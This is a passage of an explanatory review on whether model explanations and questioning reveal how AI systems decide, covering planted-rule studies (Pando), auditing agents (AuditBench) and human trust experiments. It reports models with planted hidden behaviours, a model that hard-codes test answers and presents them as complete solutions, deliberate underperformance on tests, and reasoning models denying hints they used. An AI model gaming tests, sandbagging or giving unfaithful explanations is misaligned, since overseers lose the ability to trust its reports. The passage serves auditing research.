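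The ratio was 2.6 for the probe, 1.4 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. For 37% of the trials, DeepSeek gave exactly the same probability after all the evidence it had quoted was removed. Between 16% and 19% of the language models' quotations didn't appear in the plan, even allowing for small differences in wording. The probe had no advantage on a second task, predicting the number of participants, where all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

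Invented quotations are a clear fault. The ratios are harder to interpret, because Shen tests each method on its own predictions. The probe uses a limited list of concepts, so a few passages can account for much of its output. A language model may draw on the whole plan, or work out the deleted information from what remains. Its prediction would then barely change when the quoted passages were deleted, even if they had influenced it. The comparison does show that, for predictions about whether a trial will finish, a reader can rely more on the probe's evidence than on the language model's. But the probe's evidence explains only the probe's own predictions, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Terra made a different one.

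### What follow-up questions can add

A follow-up question can fill a gap in an explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model says a monkey wouldn't outlive a human and explains this by comparing their average lifespans. Readers disagreed about whether this explanation predicts the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because they didn't know what lifespans the model would assume for those animals. A questioner could ask the model what lifespans it assumes. Chen and colleagues suggest studying explanations in dialogue for this reason, but they tested each explanation on its own.

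She can also ask the model what change to the input would reverse its answer, and then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at proposing edits that change their own answers. When the prompt guided models with a rationale, their edits became smaller and closer to what people would choose, but they were less faithful as explanations because they changed the answer less often.

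Asking the model whether its explanation is true adds much less, since the reply is another output with the same weaknesses. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using those hints to answer it. An admission isn't reliable either, because asking whether the professor's opinion influenced the answer suggests a reply, and language models often go along with suggestions.

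The conversation can also distort the result. Once a model has given a reason, that reason is part of the input for its next reply, so the model may stay consistent with it whether or not it is true. In Young's experiment, just telling models that they had chosen an answer before changed 650 answers. Unless researchers have trained the model to follow a known rule, the questioner has no record to compare the reason with. If the model says that it refused an applicant over a missed payment, she should submit the same file with a clean payment record in a new conversation and see whether the model approves it.

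## Tests on models whose rule is known

Researchers can create the missing record by training a model to follow a rule they have chosen. They can then check an inferred account of how the model decides against that rule. With an ordinary model, they can only test the account's predictions, and a wrong account can pass, as the home-ownership rule does on the bank's usual applicants. Amitai and colleagues could mark people's answers about the faulty car because they had chosen what made it crash, whereas Mertes and colleagues had to assume that their X-ray classifier relied on cloudiness.

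### Ten random queries

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted rules in 720 copies of a small language model. Each rule gives a yes/no answer, based on ten fields, to one of three questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates its policy. Five fields have two possible values, such as new or used for a car, and five are whole numbers, such as the car's price.

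Each rule is a decision tree with a depth between 1 and 4. A tree of depth 1 makes one comparison, for example "buy the car if it is used". A tree of depth 3 checks three fields before answering, and the order and thresholds can vary between branches. The researchers drew the trees at random, so the rules don't have to make sense.

The researchers trained each model on 100,000 cases and kept it only if it gave the decision tree's answer on more than 95% of 2,000 new cases. A third of the models learned to give true reasons for their answers. Another third learned to give false reasons, taken from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer without giving reasons.

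Two language models acted as the questioner. GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the model's answers and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 new cases. The written rule's fidelity is the share of these predictions that were correct. For the models that learned no reasons, the table compares this fidelity with that of two simple programs.

| Depth of planted rule | GPT-5.1's written rule | Copying the answer of the most similar query | Program that knows the rule is a tree |
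|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 72.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 59.0% | 58.2% |

The trees give "yes" for between 40% and 60% of cases, so someone who knew only which answer was more common could score between 50% and 60% by always giving it. A score of 57.2% therefore shows very little grasp of the rule. Always giving the more common answer among the ten queries actually scored about 48%, which suggests that the test cases were split almost evenly and that the written rules were slightly better than guessing. But at depth 4, copying the answer of the most similar query worked as well as the written rules, without any account of the rule.

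The main problem was probably that ten random answers contain too little information, not that GPT-5.1 reasoned badly. The program in the last column generated 200,000 random trees, discarded any that contradicted the ten answers, and used a vote among the rest to make its predictions. It was given the form of the rule and still did only 1 to 3 points better than GPT-5.1. Even if every field had only two values, there would be more than seven million possible rules of depth 4, and ten yes/no answers can distinguish at most 1,024.

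### True and false reasons

In another version of the test, GPT-5.1 also saw a short stated reason for each of the ten answers.

| What the models learned to give | Accuracy from queries alone | Accuracy with stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| True reasons | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| False reasons | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| No reasons | 75.0% | 76.4% |

True reasons added 8.8 points, while false ones subtracted 1.9 points, a loss small enough to be due to chance. The false reasons still affected the written rules. When GPT-5.1 read false reasons, it mentioned fields from the false tree 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

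The false reasons may have done little damage because GPT-5.1 could check them against the answers. They came from a tree that did not control the output, so the same reason could accompany a "yes" in one case and a "no" in another. An ordinary language model's false reasons may fit its answers much better and so be harder to detect.

Even when the reasons were true, almost a fifth of the predictions were wrong. Each reason describes only the branch that one case followed, so ten reasons can cover at most ten of the 16 branches in a tree of depth 4. The researchers also cut each reason off after ten tokens (words or parts of words).

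### What internal access can add

If a model's stated reasons already reveal its whole rule, looking inside the model can't improve anyone's predictions. A study that ignores this may credit an internal method with a discovery that the questioner could have made just by asking. Zhong and colleagues express the point as a bound:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

D is the set of queries, V is the stated reasons, W is the output of an internal method, X is a new case and Y is the model's output for X. Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the information in brackets. The conditional mutual information, I, measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

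The left side holds because anyone who has W can ignore it, so the best possible accuracy can't fall. For the right side, the best predictor always chooses the more probable output, so W can help only by changing the probabilities. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the average change, which Pinsker's inequality limits to the square root of half the information.

Suppose W supplies 0.02 units of information, where the result of a fair coin toss supplies 0.69. Accuracy can then rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If W supplies no new information, accuracy can't rise.

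The bound applies to a perfect predictor, and a real questioner may use the information poorly or be misled by it. The bound can also be higher than any achievable gain. If W revealed which of two equally likely answers was correct, the formula would allow a gain of 59 percentage points, but accuracy could rise by only 50, from 50% to 100%.

In the experiments, only gradient-based attributions helped consistently. The simpler version measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each field. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.9 points across the three groups of models. Relevance patching, which traces the output back through the network using modified rules, raised it by 3.7 to 6.4 points. It helped most when there were few queries, adding about 10 points with three queries for models that gave false reasons or none. But for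 models that gave true reasons, reading those reasons worked better than relevance patching.

Four other internal methods never beat queries alone by more than half a point. They included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate numbers into words. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what the scores depended on in the car models. Whether a field was in the planted rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% of the variation in the simpler gradients' scores, but at most about 2% for the other methods they analysed. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whatever the rule. Such a score can show that a model is processing a car's brand, but not that the brand affects its decision.

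The researchers then had Claude Code, a coding agent, look for a better method. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by only 0.8 to 2 points.

### Finding the right fields but the wrong rule

Accuracy doesn't show whether a questioner chose the wrong fields or combined the right ones wrongly. Zhong and colleagues therefore also compared the fields named in each written rule with those the model really used. Precision is the share of named fields that are right, and recall is the share of the right fields that the written rule names. Field F1 combines them:

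F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the loan example, the rule with the better list of fields predicts less accurately. The home-ownership rule uses three fields, two of them correct, so its F1 is 67%, and its fidelity is 87.5%. The rule that approves anyone who meets at least two of the three true conditions uses all the right fields, so its F1 is 100%, but its fidelity is only 62.5%.

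The table shows both measures for Pando's models without reasons, using queries alone and then adding relevance patching.

| Depth | Accuracy, queries alone | Accuracy, with relevance patching | Field F1, queries alone | Field F1, with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

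At depth 4, relevance patching raised F1 by almost 23 points but accuracy by less than 4. One reason is that the written rules still left out more than half of the relevant fields, although 81% of the fields they included were relevant. The other is that a tree of depth 4 has 15 comparisons and 16 branches, and each branch has its own answer. If the branches are equally common, a questioner who already knew all four fields and every threshold would still reach only between seven and eight branches on average with ten random queries. She would have to guess the answers for the rest, and would score about 74%.

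### Looking for an unknown behaviour

Pando's questioner knows which ten fields could matter, but someone investigating a chatbot has no such list. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in a large language model in four different ways. For example, some models flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The models rarely admit to their behaviour when asked directly.

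The questioner was an agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk freely to the model being tested and choose each message based on earlier replies. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set.

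The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool generated a large, varied batch of test inputs and raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internal computations.

Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient. An agent that listed ten common chatbot faults without asking the model anything would sometimes succeed, since flattery and deferring to users are both among the 14 behaviours. Even when one of the ten guesses is right, an auditor still has to work out which one.

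Success depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified an unusually strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17. It rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers, which appears only when someone in the conversation claims to be one. As with any rare behaviour, asking more of the usual questions is unlikely to reveal it.

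Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but the researchers had planted them differently. A success rate on planted models therefore depends on how the models were made as well as on how well the agent asks questions.

### Useful evidence that the agent failed to use

Some tools produced good evidence but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found several causes.

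The agent never used one tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs, a tool distracted the agent. Given summaries of 50 earlier test conversations, it succeeded in only 30.9% of runs, fewer than with chat alone. When it read the summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which it almost never raised with chat alone. With the summaries, the agent found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

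The agent also misread evidence that pointed directly at the answer. When one model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that only produces the expected answers to the test cases and presents it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder found activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for that kind of cheating. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

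In these cases, the agent had relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. It's easier to recognise that a clue fits a known behaviour than to work out the behaviour from the clue. Researchers who test a tool by checking whether its output contains relevant clues may therefore overestimate how much it will help a questioner who doesn't know the answer.

### How far planted models resemble ordinary ones

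Planting a rule can damage a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of Pando's models that had learned to answer without giving reasons. On a scale where the original language model scores 100%, these models scored 85.7% for conversation quality and 46.7% for how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. The researchers then planted the same rules with a different training method, which restored much of what the models had lost.

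The logit lens tended to become more useful in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. Its poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to damage from training. The evidence is only a correlation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show that the logit lens would beat queries alone on undamaged models. Zhong and colleagues had tried to protect some models by mixing ordinary text into their training, but the weaker methods still didn't work.

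Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a model that answers medical questions. Depending on the version, it favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. A second language model, the investigator, saw ten biased answers and then had 15 turns to investigate. Across 163 models, the investigator identified the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. When it could only chat with the models, it did much better on those that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A high success rate may therefore reflect how readily a model mentions its rule, and be a poor guide to how the investigator would do with a model that mentions its rule less.

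The planted rule may not describe everything the model does. One model with the age bias gave the biased answer in only about three quarters of the cases meant to trigger it, so a correct statement of the bias would wrongly predict the rest. Models can also have habits from before the rule was planted. In AuditBench, an agent could discover one of these habits and still fail, because only the planted behaviour counts as a correct answer.

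### Shortcuts that users don't suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations of image classifiers reveal planted shortcuts to people who don't already suspect them. One classifier judges a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who hadn't reached puberty, so the classifier could recognize those images by the tag alone. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

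To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the model had put in other classes. If the model switched to the linked class more than 85% of the time, they counted it as relying on the shortcut. They counted a model as sound only if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

They then compared each model's heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. Identical images score 1, and two random images score close to 0. On hand X-rays with the tag, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the maps showed a visible shortcut. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21.

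The maps also highlighted tags that had no effect. On photographs of dogs, a gradient method scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't. A user therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model uses it. Adding or removing the tag and checking the output would be a better test.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On these, the similarity between the maps of shortcut models and sound models was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues count scores below 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the methods produced noticeably different maps. The researchers still conclude that the maps wouldn't alert the user to the shortcut. The stronger argument for this conclusion is that a user normally has only one model's map, and it can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

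The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
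|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median rating for the shortcut model never fell below 3, the middle of the scale, when people had no warning. Among people who were warned, it fell to 2 only for those who saw concept scores. Concept scores measure how sensitive a model's output is to a concept someone has chosen to test, so they can reveal a shortcut only if someone already suspects it.

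The ratings are a little more encouraging than the paper suggests. Even without a warning, people given heat maps or concept scores rated the shortcut model one point lower than the sound one, while people given only predictions rated the two models equally. The explanations may have made people more cautious. But someone can distrust a model without knowing what is wrong with it, so the ratings don't show how many people identified the shortcut.

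*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. A high score would mean that the explanation contains useful information, but a person could still miss it, as AuditBench's agent missed good clues.

### Whether the results apply to people

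The questioners in Pando and AuditBench were language models. Adebayo and colleagues studied people, but their participants rated models based on explanations and didn't choose queries. None of these results directly measures how well an expert would discover a planted rule by questioning a model.

Pando's queries weren't adaptive either. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) notes that other tests of whether language models can infer rules also largely fix the evidence in advance. A questioner who chose her own cases could do better. If she already knew the four fields and the thresholds in a tree of depth 4, she could use her ten queries on ten different branches, guess the other six, and score about 81%, compared with 74% for random queries. But first she would have to use some of her ten queries to find the fields.

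People might also do worse than GPT-5.1, which can compare a hundred field values at once, while a person may lose track of them. Pando's rules are random, so knowing the subject doesn't help an expert find them. With an ordinary model, she can use that knowledge to choose likely hypotheses, although it can also lead her to a sensible rule that the model doesn't follow.

Direct evidence from people is limited. In Amitai and colleagues' driving study, four of the eight people who chose their own clips named the planted trigger exactly. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two earlier exercises from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered a language model's hidden objective. In the other, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such exercises are hard to repeat because nobody can take part again after learning the answer.

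A larger study could use Pando's 720 models, since each has its own rule and Zhong and colleagues have released them all. Researchers could give people ten random cases from one model and let them choose ten cases from another model with a rule of the same depth. Comparing the two scores would show how much people gain from choosing their own questions.

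## Why people trust a wrong account

Outside experiments with planted rules, nobody grades a questioner's account of a model, so she has to decide when she understands the model well enough to stop questioning it. She may misjudge this, because people often overrate their own understanding.

### Rate, explain, rate again

People who questioned a fluent loan assistant may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, according to He and colleagues. Rozenblit and Keil, the psychologists who named this kind of overconfidence, asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena. The participants rated themselves lower after they had to explain these things or apply what they knew.

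Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, describe several likely causes, two of which apply directly to models. People who can name a system's parts often assume they know how the parts work together. They also can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, whereas they know they have finished when they name a capital city. So a questioner who has found the three fields the loan model uses could feel that she knows its rule, even though many different rules could use the same fields.

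Chromik and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that predicted, from seven features, how likely a borrower was to miss a repayment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. SHAP values determined the shading of each feature, red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load other requests, or invent one and see the prediction. Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 took part online alone. They rated their understanding from 1 (able to name the features) to 7 (knowing how much each value counts and how the features interact).

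| Average rating after | On a call (40 people) | Alone (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's risk figure would fall into, and two asked which of three applicants the model would rate highest or lowest. Someone guessing at random would average 1.86 correct answers. The people on a call averaged 2.85, and the people working alone averaged 2.66.

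People lowered their ratings after seeing their results on this test, but not after just taking it. Of those working alone, 67% did so, so they had evidently expected to do better. A low score doesn't prove that their earlier ratings were too high, because people who chose 4 on the scale were claiming only to know which features matter more than others. Ratings had risen when people first saw the explanations, but nobody tested them before that, so it's unclear whether their understanding rose too.

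### Data scientists and their own tools

Most of Chromik's participants had little experience of machine learning, but *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, studied people who build models for a living. It covered two tools, SHAP and a package that fits generalised additive models. These models add up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the whole model as a set of graphs. The researchers interviewed six people about common problems in their work, then watched 11 data scientists use the tools and surveyed 197 more.

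Jude (2020), summarising *Interpreting Interpretability*, reports that the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Chromik and colleagues, describing the same result, say the participants took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to uncover problems in the data or the model. The charts seemed to encourage quick judgements instead of careful analysis.

Technical training therefore doesn't reliably protect people from a misleading explanation. It may still help, but the study couldn't show whether it does because it had no laypeople to compare with the data scientists. Noticing that an output is absurd also takes knowledge of the subject, such as loans or skin disease, which is different from knowing how SHAP works.

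### A transparent model whose mistakes people missed

Even a completely accurate explanation can make people worse at noticing errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and half saw only its prediction. The researchers chose flats for which both models almost always gave the same rounded price, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

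In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new flat, they predicted the model's price estimate, saw that estimate, and then gave their own. Another group had no model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its outputs best. However, on the ten ordinary flats among the new ones, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and couldn't see its weights. Everyone's estimates would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

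The last two flats were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. One flat, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

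One of the two unusual flats was invented, so it had no true price. The other, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and in both experiments people who saw the model's weights made larger errors about its sale price than people who saw the model without them. People with no model made the smallest errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is information overload. People busy reading weights may not notice that a flat has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The other is anchoring, in which a number someone has seen pulls later estimates towards it. People who knew the weights could work out the model's high price, and their prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People without the weights wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower price. That lower figure stayed on their screen instead, so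 their mistaken account of the model probably helped them price the flat.

The fourth experiment partly separated the two causes. The 800 participants no longer predicted the model's output, so they couldn't anchor on a prediction of their own. Those who saw the weights still stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on one's own prediction can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a warning in red that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved their estimates further from the model's, and among those who saw it, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. This supports the overload explanation, although for one of the two flats the result (p = 0.10) doesn't rule out a smaller difference.

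The researchers, however, used the weights to work out where the model would go wrong, and designed the invented flats accordingly. The participants had the same information, but their task was to price one flat after another.

### Convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis

The flat prices had only numbers to support them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in words. In the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier's suggestions were right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Everyone saw the classifier's answer and its confidence in one of four forms, and accuracy changed as follows.

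| What came with the suggestion | Change when the suggestion was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The text had the largest effect in both directions. Averaged over all 12 photographs, it raised accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare suggestion, so it would look like the better choice in an evaluation that reported only the average. If the changes in the table held for more and less accurate classifiers, the text would raise average accuracy more than the bare suggestion whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time, although the people misled by the text would still be worse off.

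GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the text after receiving the classifier's answer. It had no information about what the classifier had relied on, so its reasons could be plausible without reflecting how the classifier decided. When the classifier mistook one harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V noted that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a standard sign of melanoma, and a layperson is unlikely to see why it isn't decisive here. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. When the classifier's suggestion was right, people also followed the text more readily than heat maps or similar photographs, even if dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor.

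The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph from hundreds of possibilities. Wrong suggestions hardly changed their accuracy with any type of explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the physicians resilient.

That conclusion is too strong. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong suggestions could hardly lower their accuracy. A physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one from the classifier would have been misled, but her score wouldn't have changed. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, and the share they classed as "deferential" was about 7 percentage points higher than among the physicians. But they counted anyone as deferential who got every case wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and on a task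 this hard, someone who ignored the suggestions could easily do that. Xu and colleagues themselves note that earlier studies outside dermatology found medical experts following wrong AI outputs. Expertise probably helps, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

### When better understanding lowers trust

Understanding how a faulty model decides should make people trust it less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Their loan model strongly favoured men, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women on test data. Each participant saw seven decisions with charts explaining them, including different decisions for a man and a woman who differed only in sex.

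Participants answered questions about what the model had decided and which features had led to that decision, and also rated how fair the model was and how much they trusted it. Across six kinds of chart, people who understood more trusted the model less (a correlation of −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues explain this with a mediation analysis, which splits a relationship into a direct part and a part that runs through a third factor. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.63 fewer points of trust through perceived bias for each extra point of comprehension, while the direct part was close to zero.

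Three further experiments changed one thing at a time.

- Adding explicit figures to a chart raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26.
- Replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations.
- Altering the charts so that the bias was harder to notice raised trust by 0.20 standard deviations, although the model was the same and comprehension barely changed.

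The last result suggests that trust is a poor measure of how good an explanation is, because a company could raise trust just by redesigning its charts. People's sense of how well they understood would do little to protect them, since it correlated only weakly (0.33) with how much they had understood.

The comprehension questions mostly tested whether people could read the chart, so a high score doesn't mean someone knew the model's decision rule. Sex is also an easy feature to suspect. Some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory just because sex was on the list, but they might not have noticed a bias that worked through postcodes. People also trusted the model much more, by 1.26 standard deviations, when they thought it would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them, which is unrelated to whether they understood it.

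### Questioning a language model about its answers

In the studies described so far, participants mostly received explanations and asked few questions of their own. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let 192 people question a language model freely to find out whether its answers were true. Working out how a model decides is a different task, but people can go wrong in the same ways.

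Each participant got four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave an answer and said how likely it was to be right, then questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 the questions directly beforehand and chosen them so that it got three of each person's four right. They also suggested ways for participants to cross-examine the model, such as asking for specific facts first or presenting each answer as a separate true-or-false question.

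Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. They did show some judgement, but on average they came to trust the model's original answer more even when it was wrong. The odds they gave it rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of them got that question right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model had simply switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participants had found contradictions in the model's replies, or worked out the right answer by approaching the question from several directions. Good questioning can therefore expose an error, but GPT-3.5 is an old model, and questioners would find fewer contradictions in a model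 that is wrong more consistently.

The clearest sign of confirmation bias comes from a second experiment, in which 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer, rated how likely it was to be right, researched it online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and rated it again. After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in the part of the study that offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

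Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who checks those will keep finding support. This resembles the positive test strategy that misleads people in Wason's task. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and was right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw them. But that group was small, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random.

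### Judging first

Committing to their own judgement before seeing a model's output might make people less biased by it. The third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offers some support for this. Nearly 1,000 people priced all twelve flats before they heard about the model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who didn't. They may have noticed the odd layouts while pricing the flats alone. But the experiment also had a shorter practice stage and no longer asked people to predict the model's output, so the order may not explain the difference.

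Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half their participants to diagnose each photograph before seeing the suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered their diagnosis with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for both laypeople and physicians. More people were deferential when the suggestion came first, but among laypeople the increase could have been due to chance. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues state more firmly that seeing wrong suggestions first led to worse outcomes. Committing to an answer first isn't enough to prevent deference, since all of Recchia's participants did so and then moved towards the model's wrong answers.

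Predicting what the model will say is different from judging the case. In Chromik and colleagues' study, making predictions lowered people's confidence only once they saw how often they had been wrong. A questioner can get the same benefit by writing down her predictions for new cases before running them, then counting her mistakes. Ordinary cases won't be enough, because the people who predicted the two-feature model best were also among those who missed its worst errors.

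### Explaining the rule

Researchers have also tested this remedy on people's understanding of models, with mixed results. When Chromik and colleagues asked people to write 50 to 100 words on how the model decides, 48% of those on a call lowered their rating of their own understanding, and the average rating fell significantly. Only 25% of people working alone lowered theirs, and the fall in their average could have been due to chance. People on a call spent an average of 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 for those working alone, so the exercise may work only when people take it seriously. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and neither study had a control group that rated itself twice without writing in between.

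People can become less confident in an account without the account getting any better. Nobody compared the predictions of people who had written an explanation with those of people who hadn't. Writing the rule down may still help by turning a vague impression that savings matter into a claim that can be tested, such as "the model refuses anyone without savings".

### Looking for a case that refutes the account

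The best evidence for this remedy comes from number puzzles. People do better on Wason's task when they look for two rules, and language models that reason in writing solved more such puzzles when Jhaveri and colleagues told them to think in opposites. None of the studies in this section randomly assigned people to look for a case that would refute their account of a model.

Two results come close. Before questioning GPT-3.5, half of Recchia's participants read arguments it had written for both possible answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions the model had originally got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The other result came from the red warning about bathrooms, which showed people the relevant fact instead of making them look for it. Somebody has to know in advance which cases are unusual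 to write a warning like that.

Suggesting what to check doesn't always help people. Half of Recchia's freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They were no more accurate than the others, and experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

### A second interpreter

Asking another person to interpret the model independently is the least tested of the four remedies. Xu and colleagues recommend a second human opinion when an AI suggestion greatly changes somebody's diagnosis, but didn't test this. DeGrave and colleagues had two dermatologists describe the altered skin images separately and then combined their judgements, but didn't measure whether the second dermatologist corrected the first one's mistakes.

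To be independent, a second person needs to start without reading the first account and choose her own queries. If she reads the account first, she is in the same position as the freelancers who read GPT-4's answer before researching it. If she works alone but uses the same four loan decisions, she may also settle on home ownership, and the two accounts will agree only because they are based on the same evidence. If the accounts differ, a good next query is any applicant for whom they predict different decisions, because the model's answer will show that at least one account is wrong.
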